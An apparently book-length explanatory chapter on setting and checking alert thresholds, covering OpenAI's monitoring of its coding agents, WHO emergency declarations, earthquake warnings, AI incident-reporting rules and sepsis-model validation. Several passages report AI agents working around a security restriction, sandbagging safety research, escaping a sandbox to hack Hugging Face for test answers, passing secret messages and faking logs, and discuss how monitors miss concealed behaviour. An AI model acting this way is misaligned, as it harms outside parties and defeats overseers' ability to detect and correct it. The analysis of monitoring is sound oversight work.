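Coding agents inside an AI company can reach some of its internal systems, read the documents and code behind its safeguards, and sometimes try to change them. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's rules, and assigns a category and a severity level. People review suspicious cases.

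Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because OpenAI's testers were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the top level, which the company reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If each takes half an hour to review, one person could handle them. This is far fewer than the network alerts a security centre receives, and OpenAI could probably lower its threshold for human review.

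The reviews led to at least one useful change. After a security restriction denied one agent access, the agent tried several ways around it before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

Because the monitor reads sessions after they end, it can't prevent an agent from doing harm during the session. OpenAI hopes to make it faster, and eventually to check actions before agents take them. A false alarm would then interrupt an employee's work, so the company might need a higher threshold for stopping an agent than for sending a session for review.

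### What zero top-level alerts can show

With no top-level alerts in, say, 20 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 7 million runs for the rate of such alerts. The rate of scheming could be much higher, because the monitor might miss it. If the monitor gives a scheming run a top-level alert half the time, five months without one are compatible with up to four scheming runs. At a detection rate of 10%, there could have been up to 28, and at 1% about 300. These limits don't depend on the total number of runs, so a total in the tens of millions is less reassuring than it seems. The limits also assume that misses are independent, but a model that had learned to avoid the monitor would escape it every time.

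OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. In a separate test, where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, its latest monitor performed perfectly, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several ways. Nobody has a collection of real scheming cases to use in setting the top threshold, so the count of zero might also mean the threshold is too high.

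The company compared the monitor's alerts with the interactions that employees reported separately. The monitor had flagged all of them, and others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a fairer check than scoring a detector against its own alerts. But employees mostly notice conspicuous behaviour, such as an agent deleting their files, which is probably easy for a monitor to detect too. The comparison therefore gives little information about how well the monitor detects concealed behaviour.

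If the monitor and the agents are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots, as the detector and the laboratory did in the contamination example. A monitor might accept an excuse that the agent finds convincing, or share its motive for hiding something. Checking the same sessions with several models, including older ones and some from other developers, reduces this risk.

The March figures also cover only OpenAI's standard coding setup. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, apparently while running in a different internal environment. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance on safety research. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions has little to detect when a model does a job badly, and lowering the threshold won't help if the score never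 rises. Comparing the model's results on closely matched tasks is more likely to expose the problem.

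## Who sets the threshold and answers for it

The cost-loss rule gives a threshold only after somebody has decided whose costs and losses to count. In the school-closure example, counting the families' costs raised the ministry's threshold from 4% to 17%. Every real system involves this choice, and whoever makes it rarely bears all the losses from acting or from failing to act.

Officials who set thresholds may also consider the blame they would personally receive for errors. Suppose a false alarm brings an official an amount of blame f and a miss brings m. The threshold that minimizes the official's expected blame is f/(f + m). For the invented country, a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, so if blame follows the same proportion, the official will choose 4%. If investigators trace only a quarter of missed outbreaks back to the official, the ratio falls to six to one and the threshold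 rises to 14%. If instead every miss is traced but only one false alarm in ten draws a complaint, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

| Who sets the threshold | Who pays for a false alarm | Who pays for a miss | Where blame probably pushes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The customer's staff | Patients or the public | Down, if the contract penalises only misses |
| Hospital | Its nurses and doctors | Patients | Up, because staff complain every day |
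| Public agency such as USGS | The public, briefly | People hurt without a warning | Up after a false alert, down after a missed disaster |
| WHO's Director-General | The affected country, in lost trade and travel | Neighbouring countries and later patients | Up, because the affected government objects at once |
| AI company | The company, or users who get worse answers | Often outsiders | Up, until an incident becomes public |

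### Vendors and hospitals

Epic lets its customers set the alert threshold for its sepsis model. In a JAMA study reported by Becker's Hospital Review, the model was most accurate at its highest scores, but it missed more cases and alerted later than two older scoring rules. Epic replied that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that the researchers' was several points higher than most customers use. In response to an earlier University of Michigan study that criticised the model, Epic had said the researchers' threshold was too low.

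Hospitals have a good reason to choose their own alert thresholds, since the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model. But a small hospital with no analysts will probably keep its initial threshold or copy a neighbour's. The vendor then sets the threshold in practice, while the hospital answers for it. A vendor could do much to help these hospitals choose by running the model on each hospital's past records and showing the expected alerts and missed cases at every score.

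Hospitals face more internal pressure to reduce false alarms than to reduce misses. A nurse who gets 20 useless alerts in a shift can complain the same day, while a missed case of sepsis may look like an illness that simply got worse. New York's ShotSpotter contract created the opposite pressure by setting targets for missed gunfire but none for false alerts.

### A public agency after a false alert

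USGS decides when ShakeAlert warns the public. After the false alert of December 2025, Mullin and colleagues asked which criteria determine whether an alert goes out. Some of these criteria were already public. The federal message system alerts phones when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0 and people should expect light shaking. The MyShake app sends alerts starting at magnitude 4.5 and weak shaking. The false alert was for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened. That estimate met both sets of thresholds, so slightly stricter ones would not have stopped the alert.

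The false alert became a political matter within a week. According to Graff, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it drew attention to federal funding cuts and layoffs. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, called the cause purely technical and the governor's remarks "deeply irresponsible". Agencies face pressure to issue fewer alerts after disputes like this. Disconnecting some Nevada stations during the investigation reduced the risk of another false alert, but it probably also slowed detection of any real earthquake nearby, and people would notice that delay only if an earthquake struck in those weeks.

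### Declaring a global emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who can overrule it. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency anyway.

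Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The event must be a communicable disease that already meets the ordinary definition. It must also meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
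- It needs rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action.

The words "high risk" allow a declaration before the harm arrives, but the regulations don't say what probability counts as high.

In August, the IHR Emergency Committee called the Ebola epidemic's growth and geographic expansion a matter of grave concern (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). On 18 November, the Director-General agreed with the committee that the epidemic remained an emergency of international concern (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). By mid-November the virus had reached 68 of Congo's health zones, but Kenya and Nigeria had no new cases and were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. An epidemic can therefore kill thousands of people in one country and still probably not meet the first condition for a pandemic emergency.

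A declaration can reduce the affected country's trade and tourism, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. WHO also depends on governments for information. If it set a very low threshold for declaring emergencies, some governments might report outbreaks later, which could delay alerts.

### AI companies judging their own models

An AI company usually sets its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises extra safeguards, and bears the burden when a model crosses one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its coming model Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company described the new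 safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own rule to its own disadvantage. However, it came only weeks after a public embarrassment, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do in an ordinary month.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to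 its own testing. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion even though it had no say in OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their access covered 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. So they could not establish whether a lower threshold for acting in May would have prevented the attack.

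Lawsuits may make such misses more expensive. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users.

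### Do officials warn too often?

False alarms can damage officials and their agencies. People often claim that officials over-warn to protect themselves, because a missed disaster can end a career while the public soon forgets a false alarm. Two flu warnings fit the claim that officials over-warn, but the public did not forget either one. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the director of the US Centers for Disease Control lost his job over the campaign. In 2009 WHO declared a flu pandemic that proved milder than many had feared. France, which had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, vaccinated about 6 million people, and European politicians spent months attacking WHO over the declaration.

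Other officials have warned too late. WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported it and after nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that officials discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. In 2009 an official told residents of L'Aquila, Italy, that a series of small tremors posed no danger, and days later an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, but an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

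Whether a warning comes too late or too early seems to depend on who can complain, and how soon. A warning that would immediately hurt an identifiable and powerful party, such as a government that fears for its trade, tends to come too late. A warning that burdens strangers tends to come too early, especially if a missed event would be easy to trace to those responsible. This pattern is drawn from famous cases, which can't show how common either error is.

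An agency over-warns only if it alerts when the probability of the event is below the cost-loss ratio of the people it serves, so counting false alarms can't show whether it does. At the ministry's strict setting, 59% of alerts are false, yet that setting is the best of the three. Agencies seldom publish an estimate of the cost-loss ratio.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

One way to make blame fairer is to have a forecaster state the probability and an accountable official decide what probability is high enough to act on. Roulston and Smith argue that any forecaster who issues a plain warning has already made assumptions about users' costs and their tolerance of false alarms. They think forecasters who won't state and defend those assumptions should publish only probabilities.

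The split also makes it easier to tell who is responsible for an error. The forecaster is responsible if the stated probabilities are poorly calibrated, and the ministry is if it doesn't act on a correct forecast of 30%.

Issuing probabilities instead of yes-or-no alerts does not suit every system. People cannot weigh a probability in the five seconds before an earthquake's shaking arrives, and a school closure still needs one threshold for everybody. Some detectors produce uncalibrated scores, which cannot be read as probabilities. Forecasters can also use probabilities to avoid accountability, since no single event proves a 30% forecast wrong. A nervous minister may press for a yes or no so that the forecaster shares the blame.

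A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. To accept a hypothesis, they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all and can simply report probabilities. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a stated probability, such as 8%, is itself a claim that somebody has to accept on limited evidence.

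Rudner's point applies to the ministry, whose forecaster decides how many linked cases make an outbreak and whether to discard a clinic's doubtful reports. Both choices change the probability before anyone applies a threshold. Separating the forecaster's role from the official's still helps because the official's threshold is public, but the forecaster should publish these choices too.

### Triggers agreed before the disaster

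Some humanitarian funds set the threshold before there is a forecast to dispute, an approach called anticipatory action. The fund, the aid agencies and usually the country's weather or flood service agree on a trigger, a budget and a list of actions. When a forecast crosses the trigger, the fund releases the money without a new appeal to donors.

In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund had agreed to start preparations if a flood model put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood above 50%. A second forecast, closer to the event, would release the money for aid. In July the fund paid $5.2 million to three UN agencies before the river peaked. Researchers later found that households that received about $53 in advance were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not.

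If the forecasts are calibrated, a 50% trigger means that, over many years, at most half of the activations will be for floods that don't come. Aid workers call this "acting in vain", and donors accept it when they approve the plan. The usual safeguard is to choose help that has some value even without a flood. Suppose a $50 payment averts $150 of hardship in a flood. If it does no good otherwise, the break-even probability is the cost-loss ratio, 50/150, or 33%. If it does $30 of good for a poor family in a dry year, the break-even probability falls to (50 − 30)/(150 − 30), or 17%.

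By that reckoning 50% looks strict. But a limited budget is a reason to be strict, because money spent on a doubtful forecast in July is not available for a near-certain flood in August.

The interests of the people who negotiate a threshold matter as much as the forecasts. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to poor countries in an epidemic. Investors would lose their capital if the trigger was met, so a false alarm would cost them money, but the people who would be harmed by a missed epidemic were not buying the bonds. For Ebola, the trigger required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people there but only a handful in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had reached nearly every country.

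A trigger agreed in advance protects officials from blame on the day of an event, because nobody has to choose under pressure. It also moves the argument to the earlier negotiation, where a bad trigger is much harder for the public to notice.

### When the law requires a report

AI law has thresholds of its own, which decide when a company must tell the authorities about an incident.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
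|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
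| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

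Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside it. The models may have used deception, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it is hard to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A developer has to be satisfied that an incident meets every condition. If an incident had a 70% chance of meeting each of three independent conditions, it would have only a 34% chance of meeting them all. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often need a report to find out whether the conditions hold.

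At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The METR and Redwood report, published later that month, presented evidence that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, although the other conditions remain in doubt.

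The cost-loss rule suggests a far lower threshold for a first report. California asks only for a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If preparing this costs $5,000 and an early warning could avert $10 million in losses, a report is worthwhile once the probability of those losses exceeds 0.05%. In most cases, though, California requires a report only after someone has died or been injured, so regulators get no lead time on that incident.

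The EU's definition also depends mostly on harm, but it has no $1 billion floor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, so the rules for general-purpose models matter more for now. Companies that sign the voluntary code promise to submit an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. That promise would arguably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

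### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, are due by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the underlying accord is nonbinding, so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

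California is moving towards compulsory rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals for state safety standards, wider incident reporting and the power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these is law yet, but Newsom has signed two bills that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Wider reporting would give the state's emergency office its own alerts to handle, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats how to sort incident reports as a choice California still has to make.

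None of these measures specifies how sensitive a company's own monitor has to be. SB 53 requires large developers to define and publish how they set their capability thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. Its 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. If a monitor catches half of all serious incidents and one in five of those meets the legal definition, regulators will hear about a tenth of all serious incidents. A competitor whose monitor catches 90% will file almost twice as many reports for the same behaviour and look more dangerous.

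An auditor could correct for this by testing both monitors on the same staged incidents and publishing the miss rates. The deadlines don't require that, and they give outsiders such as Hugging Face no say in what miss rate is acceptable.

### Putting the decision in writing

Any organisation can write down its threshold and the reasons for it without waiting for a law. The ministry could do this for its strict setting in one page.

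| Entry | What the ministry would write |
|---|---|
| Owner | The chief epidemiologist, by name |
| Response | Send a team to the district |
| Cost assumptions | $20,000 for a team; $500,000 averted if it arrives in time; so respond above 4% |
| Losses left out | Families' costs if schools close, which the ministry counts at the later step of closing a district |
| Expected alerts | About nine a year, of which about four are real |
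| Expected misses | One or two outbreaks a year |
| Review date | Every September, before the flu season, and after any change to the detector or its data |
| Override | The duty officer may send a team without an alert; only the owner may suspend alerts, for at most seven days; both must record the reason the same day |

One person should own the threshold, because committee members can easily assume that someone else is watching it. The owner should also have authority over the staff who answer the alerts, or at least a say in how many staff there are. If a vendor supplied the original threshold, the page should list who checked it against local records and when.

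Writing down which losses were left out shows who might object. Families could see that the ministry had not counted losses from school closures at this step, and ask where it had counted them. An AI company might list "damage to other companies' systems" as left out, and Hugging Face would have had good reason to question that omission.

The override rule needs to cover both raising and cancelling an alert, and specify who must be told. At Kenwood High School, the principal passed the gun alert on to the police after officials had cancelled it.

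Officials will most want to leave the expected number of misses blank, because they won't like signing a page that predicts one or two undetected outbreaks a year. Without that number, the first missed outbreak looks like negligence even if the ministry knowingly accepted the risk. The threshold's owner then has a strong incentive to lower it after each miss and raise it after each run of complaints.

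## Checking a threshold after the system is running

The ministry's one-page record predicts about nine alerts and one or two missed outbreaks a year. Both figures come from old data, so they may be wrong on the first day or become wrong later. The ministry can start checking them before any staff receive an alert.

### A silent run first

In a silent run, the software scores live data and logs the alerts it would have sent, but the people who would respond don't see them. *The silent trial* describes a model that uses images to assess whether an infant's swollen kidney is blocked. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent run, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for this, the model had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of silent data.

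Silent runs also expose errors in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models inside hospital records, describes developers who excluded patients based on facts that nobody knows at the time of the prediction. For example, a model built only on patients who stayed at least two days will be used on many patients who go home the same day.

The ministry can also use the log to check whether the system produces about as many alerts as expected. A three-month run at the strict setting should produce about two alerts, which is too few for a useful comparison. Because the software records every score, the ministry can instead count the weeks with scores that crossed the loose threshold. There should be about 66. If there are 130, something differs from the old records, and the ministry can look for the cause before sending out any teams.

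A silent run can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it creates a difficulty if the scores seem to show a real emergency. The ministry should decide beforehand who may issue an alert during the run and at what score. Silent testing is also harder in hospitals that already depend on a model. Wong and colleagues, who validated the second version of Epic's sepsis model, would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed live alerts to care for patients. The new version therefore sent the alerts while the old one kept scoring in the background.

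There is no agreed way to conduct these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a worldwide review that found wide variation in how hospitals run them and what they measure.

### Comparing stated probabilities with what happened

If the detector outputs probabilities, the next check is a reliability table. The operator groups past cases by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of cases that turned out to be real. The ministry has only five outbreaks a year, so it needs about ten years of data, or 52,000 district-weeks, for this check.

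| Stated probability | District-weeks | Average stated | Outbreaks expected | Outbreaks that occurred | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 51,433 | 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 0.01% |
| 4% to 20% | 479 | 8% | 38 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Above 20% | 88 | 60% | 53 | 36 | 41% |

This detector ranks districts very well, with an AUROC of about 0.97. Outbreaks are about 200 times as common in the middle band as in the lowest, and far more common still in the highest. But the detector overstates the risk in both upper bands. The ministry sends a team whenever the stated probability exceeds 4%, so it sends one for all 479 district-weeks in the middle band, where outbreaks actually occur 2.3% of the time. Those trips cost $9.6 million over the ten years and avert $5.5 million in losses.

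With only eleven outbreaks, the true frequency in that band could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 4.1%. The stated 8% is clearly too high, but the trips may just about break even. The ministry can raise its threshold on the stated scale or, better, recalibrate the probabilities so that a stated 4% matches a true frequency of 4%. Narrower bands would show more precisely where the true risk passes 4%, but each would hold only a few outbreaks.

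Some agencies publish comparisons of their forecast probabilities with what happened. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* plots the stated chance that a tropical storm would form within two or seven days against how often one did. It also shows how many forecasts fell into each probability band, so readers can see which points rest on few cases.

### Sampling below the threshold

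Reliability tables need a record of every real event. An AI company that monitors sessions for misuse has no such record if nobody reads the sessions that didn't trigger an alert, so it has to read some of them.

Suppose the monitor leaves one million sessions unflagged in a month. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged sessions could be bad, which is 1,000 misses. If the monitor caught 500 bad sessions that month, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

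Reading more sessions lowers the limit on misses slowly, and it takes 30,000 reviews to bring it down to 100. The company can get a lower limit with fewer reviews if missed sessions tend to score near the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 980,000 without finding a miss. The miss rate just below the threshold is then at most 0.15%, or 30 misses. If at least half of all misses fall in that band, there are at most about 60 in total, and the monitor's sensitivity is at least 89%.

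That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about where misses fall. Without it, the 1,000 reviews of lower-scoring sessions are consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or 2,940 misses, so the uneven sample gives a worse guarantee than the random one. The company can test the assumption by running known bad sessions through the monitor and checking how many of the missed ones score just below the threshold. The assumption is most doubtful for an attacker, or a model, that has learned to look harmless, because its sessions may score near zero.

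Each bad session that reviewers find also represents bad sessions they didn't read. They read a tenth of the upper band, so one bad session there represents ten. One in the lower group represents 980. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad sessions they read, all of these limits double.

### Planting test events

An operator can also insert known events into the live system and see whether anyone responds. This shows whether the detector still performs as well as it did against staged attacks before launch.

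Detectors often stop working without anybody noticing. PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* summarises a study of hospital alert software in which nearly all health systems had experienced malfunctions, most of them within the previous year. The causes included software updates, changes to data codes, faults in connected systems and people accidentally switching rules on or off. Many of the malfunctions went undetected for some time.

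When a detector raises no alerts, it is hard to tell whether it is broken or the period is quiet. At the ministry's strict setting, a working detector goes three months without an alert about one time in nine. If the ministry plants one artificial outbreak in the data every week, it will usually learn of a complete breakdown within a week. If the detector catches every planted outbreak for 60 weeks, the ministry can also say that it misses at most about 5% of events like those.

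Planted events can also be mistaken for real ones, as NORAD's simulated attack was in 1979. Each one needs a label that responders can't see but someone on duty can check at once, and a planned stopping point. The operator must also leave planted events out of the alert statistics, or 52 successful tests a year will outweigh nine real alerts.

### When the response changes the record

The checks so far assume that the record shows what would have happened without the alerts, which is no longer true once staff act on them. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 illnesses. The record now shows 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If the model also missed ten patients who became seriously ill, its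 recorded sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. More effective treatment makes the model look worse, and a hospital that trusts the record may raise the threshold or switch the model off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment affects the measured performance of a published hospital model. Its measured AUROC fell sharply as they made treatment more frequent and more effective, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, where alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

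The opposite error is to credit a model with detecting what doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this inflated the apparent performance of Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan. The study evaluated the model three times at a threshold of 6, using 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

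| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients. The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, and in 85% of sepsis stays at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Excluding scores made after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC most, to 0.53, while excluding those made after a fluid order hardly changed it. Some of the decline may come from having less data early in a stay, and a lactate order doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis.

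Epic's second version does much better. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors' first orders, its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems. But they point out that an alert can help create the record that confirms it, because their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small, but the old model had already been sending alerts for years.

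### Designs that recover the missing outcome

The most direct solution is to withhold some alerts at random. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a "hold-out set" of patients who can get all the usual treatments but whose doctors never see their scores. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows whether the alerts help, as in a clinical trial.

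The drawback of a hold-out set is that some patients go without alerts. In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 9 flagged about 4,800 patients with sepsis in five and a half months. Withholding alerts for 5% of them would have affected about 240 patients. This is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts save lives. Ansari and colleagues argue that it becomes much harder to defend once staff rely on a tool and it becomes standard care.

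They propose correcting the recorded outcomes instead. An analyst estimates how much the treatment lowers the risk and how many extra patients received it because of the model, then adds the prevented illnesses to the recorded ones. In the example above, adding 20 prevented cases to the 20 recorded ones restores the positive predictive value to 40%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

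The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and an analyst can't prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet fit a sepsis model that rescores everyone every 15 minutes. Medical practice also keeps changing for reasons unrelated to the model, which limits what causal modelling can recover from the record. This limitation is part of the case for hold-out sets.

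*DEPLOYR* suggests a third design, which needs neither withheld alerts nor a model of the treatment. If staff see an alert only above a threshold of 9, patients who score just under 9 are nearly the same as those who score just over it, apart from the alert. Comparing the two groups' outcomes, a method called regression discontinuity, estimates the alert's effect on patients near the threshold. The cost-loss rule requires this estimate because a small change in the threshold affects only those patients. The comparison is invalid if staff can see the scores of patients who didn't trigger an alert.

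### Drift, and hospitals that differ

A threshold that passed every check last year can fail this year because of drift, which is a change in the population or the data. For example, patients get older, treatments improve and laboratories change how they measure things. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

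COVID-19 caused drift within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at a threshold of 6. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 953 patients a day, or 9% of those in hospital. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 a day, or 21%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

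Hospitals can differ from one another as much as one hospital changes over time. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The first Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the nine hospitals. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of patients, had the lowest. A higher base rate normally makes alerts more likely to be correct, but here the model's weaker performance offset part of that gain.

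The review of 22 studies of Epic's tools found that results varied widely between sites for all five tools it pooled. A threshold of 45 on Epic's end-of-life index caught 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer but 23% among older people in general. Epic's own performance figures were too high for three tools, including the sepsis model. Its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, did about as well in outside tests (0.79) as Epic had reported (0.80). According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt some current models to their own patients.

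Some models do transfer well. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 visits, the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites. The comparison with Epic's model isn't entirely fair, because sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

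Even this result isn't enough to set the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252 at the four sites. Two departments using the same score could therefore get noticeably different shares of correct alerts.

### Watching the alert rate

Operators often learn outcomes too late to detect drift quickly. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking a substitute that is available sooner, such as how well a model of 30-day survival predicts five-day survival. The alert rate is available even sooner because it doesn't require outcomes. Operators can plot it on a control chart, a tool also used to monitor factories and disease counts, with limits three standard deviations above and below its usual level.

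In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals flagged 9.0% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so the upper limit would have been 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the second week of the pandemic, when it reached 10.6%. Michigan's pause came three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A chart of the raw number of alerts would have signalled two weeks later than the chart of the share, because patient numbers were falling at the same time. One hospital's figures vary more than the combined figures of 24, so a local chart would have been somewhat slower to signal.

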